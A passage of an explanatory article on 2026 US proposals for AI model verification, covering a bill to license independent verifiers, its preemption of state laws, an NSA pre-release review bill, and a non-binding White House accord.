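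Developers would still hire their own verifiers, but the Commerce Department would license the verifiers, and the bill includes rules on conflicts of interest. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has campaigned for independent verification, supports the bill partly because the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable. This would give verifiers a reason not to favour the developers who hire them. Fathom also wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

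A shortage of verifiers could be as restrictive as a ban. Amuse on X warns that if only a few organisations qualified, a developer might wait months for an assessment while its money ran out. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examine the market for verifiers every year. These reviews might reveal a shortage, but they wouldn't train new verifiers.

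The bill's future is uncertain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and said a combined AI package could reach a House vote in December. The bill would also replace state safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to Trahan's office. The original version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in areas including third-party audits.

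On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would override weaker state laws but keep stronger ones. Illinois's audit requirements would survive if they protected the public better than the federal rules. She had not published the new text by 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress. Their approach to AI is still unclear, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

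Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November with Republican Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a 30-day review, with a possible 30-day extension, after which developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations. If the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

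With NSA reviews, developers would not pay their own examiners, and the agency could use classified tests. But outsiders might learn little about how the agency reached its conclusions, and the reviews would focus on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Independent auditors would still need to check whether a company monitors its customers or protects its weights after release.

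The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is much less demanding. President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed it in late September. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but Reuters reported that the accord doesn't specify how companies should carry it out. A developer could invite a friendly consultant for a week, keep the report secret and claim to have complied. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The accord would be more useful if the companies agreed to minimum terms for access, payment and publication, so that the public could tell when one of them broke its promise.
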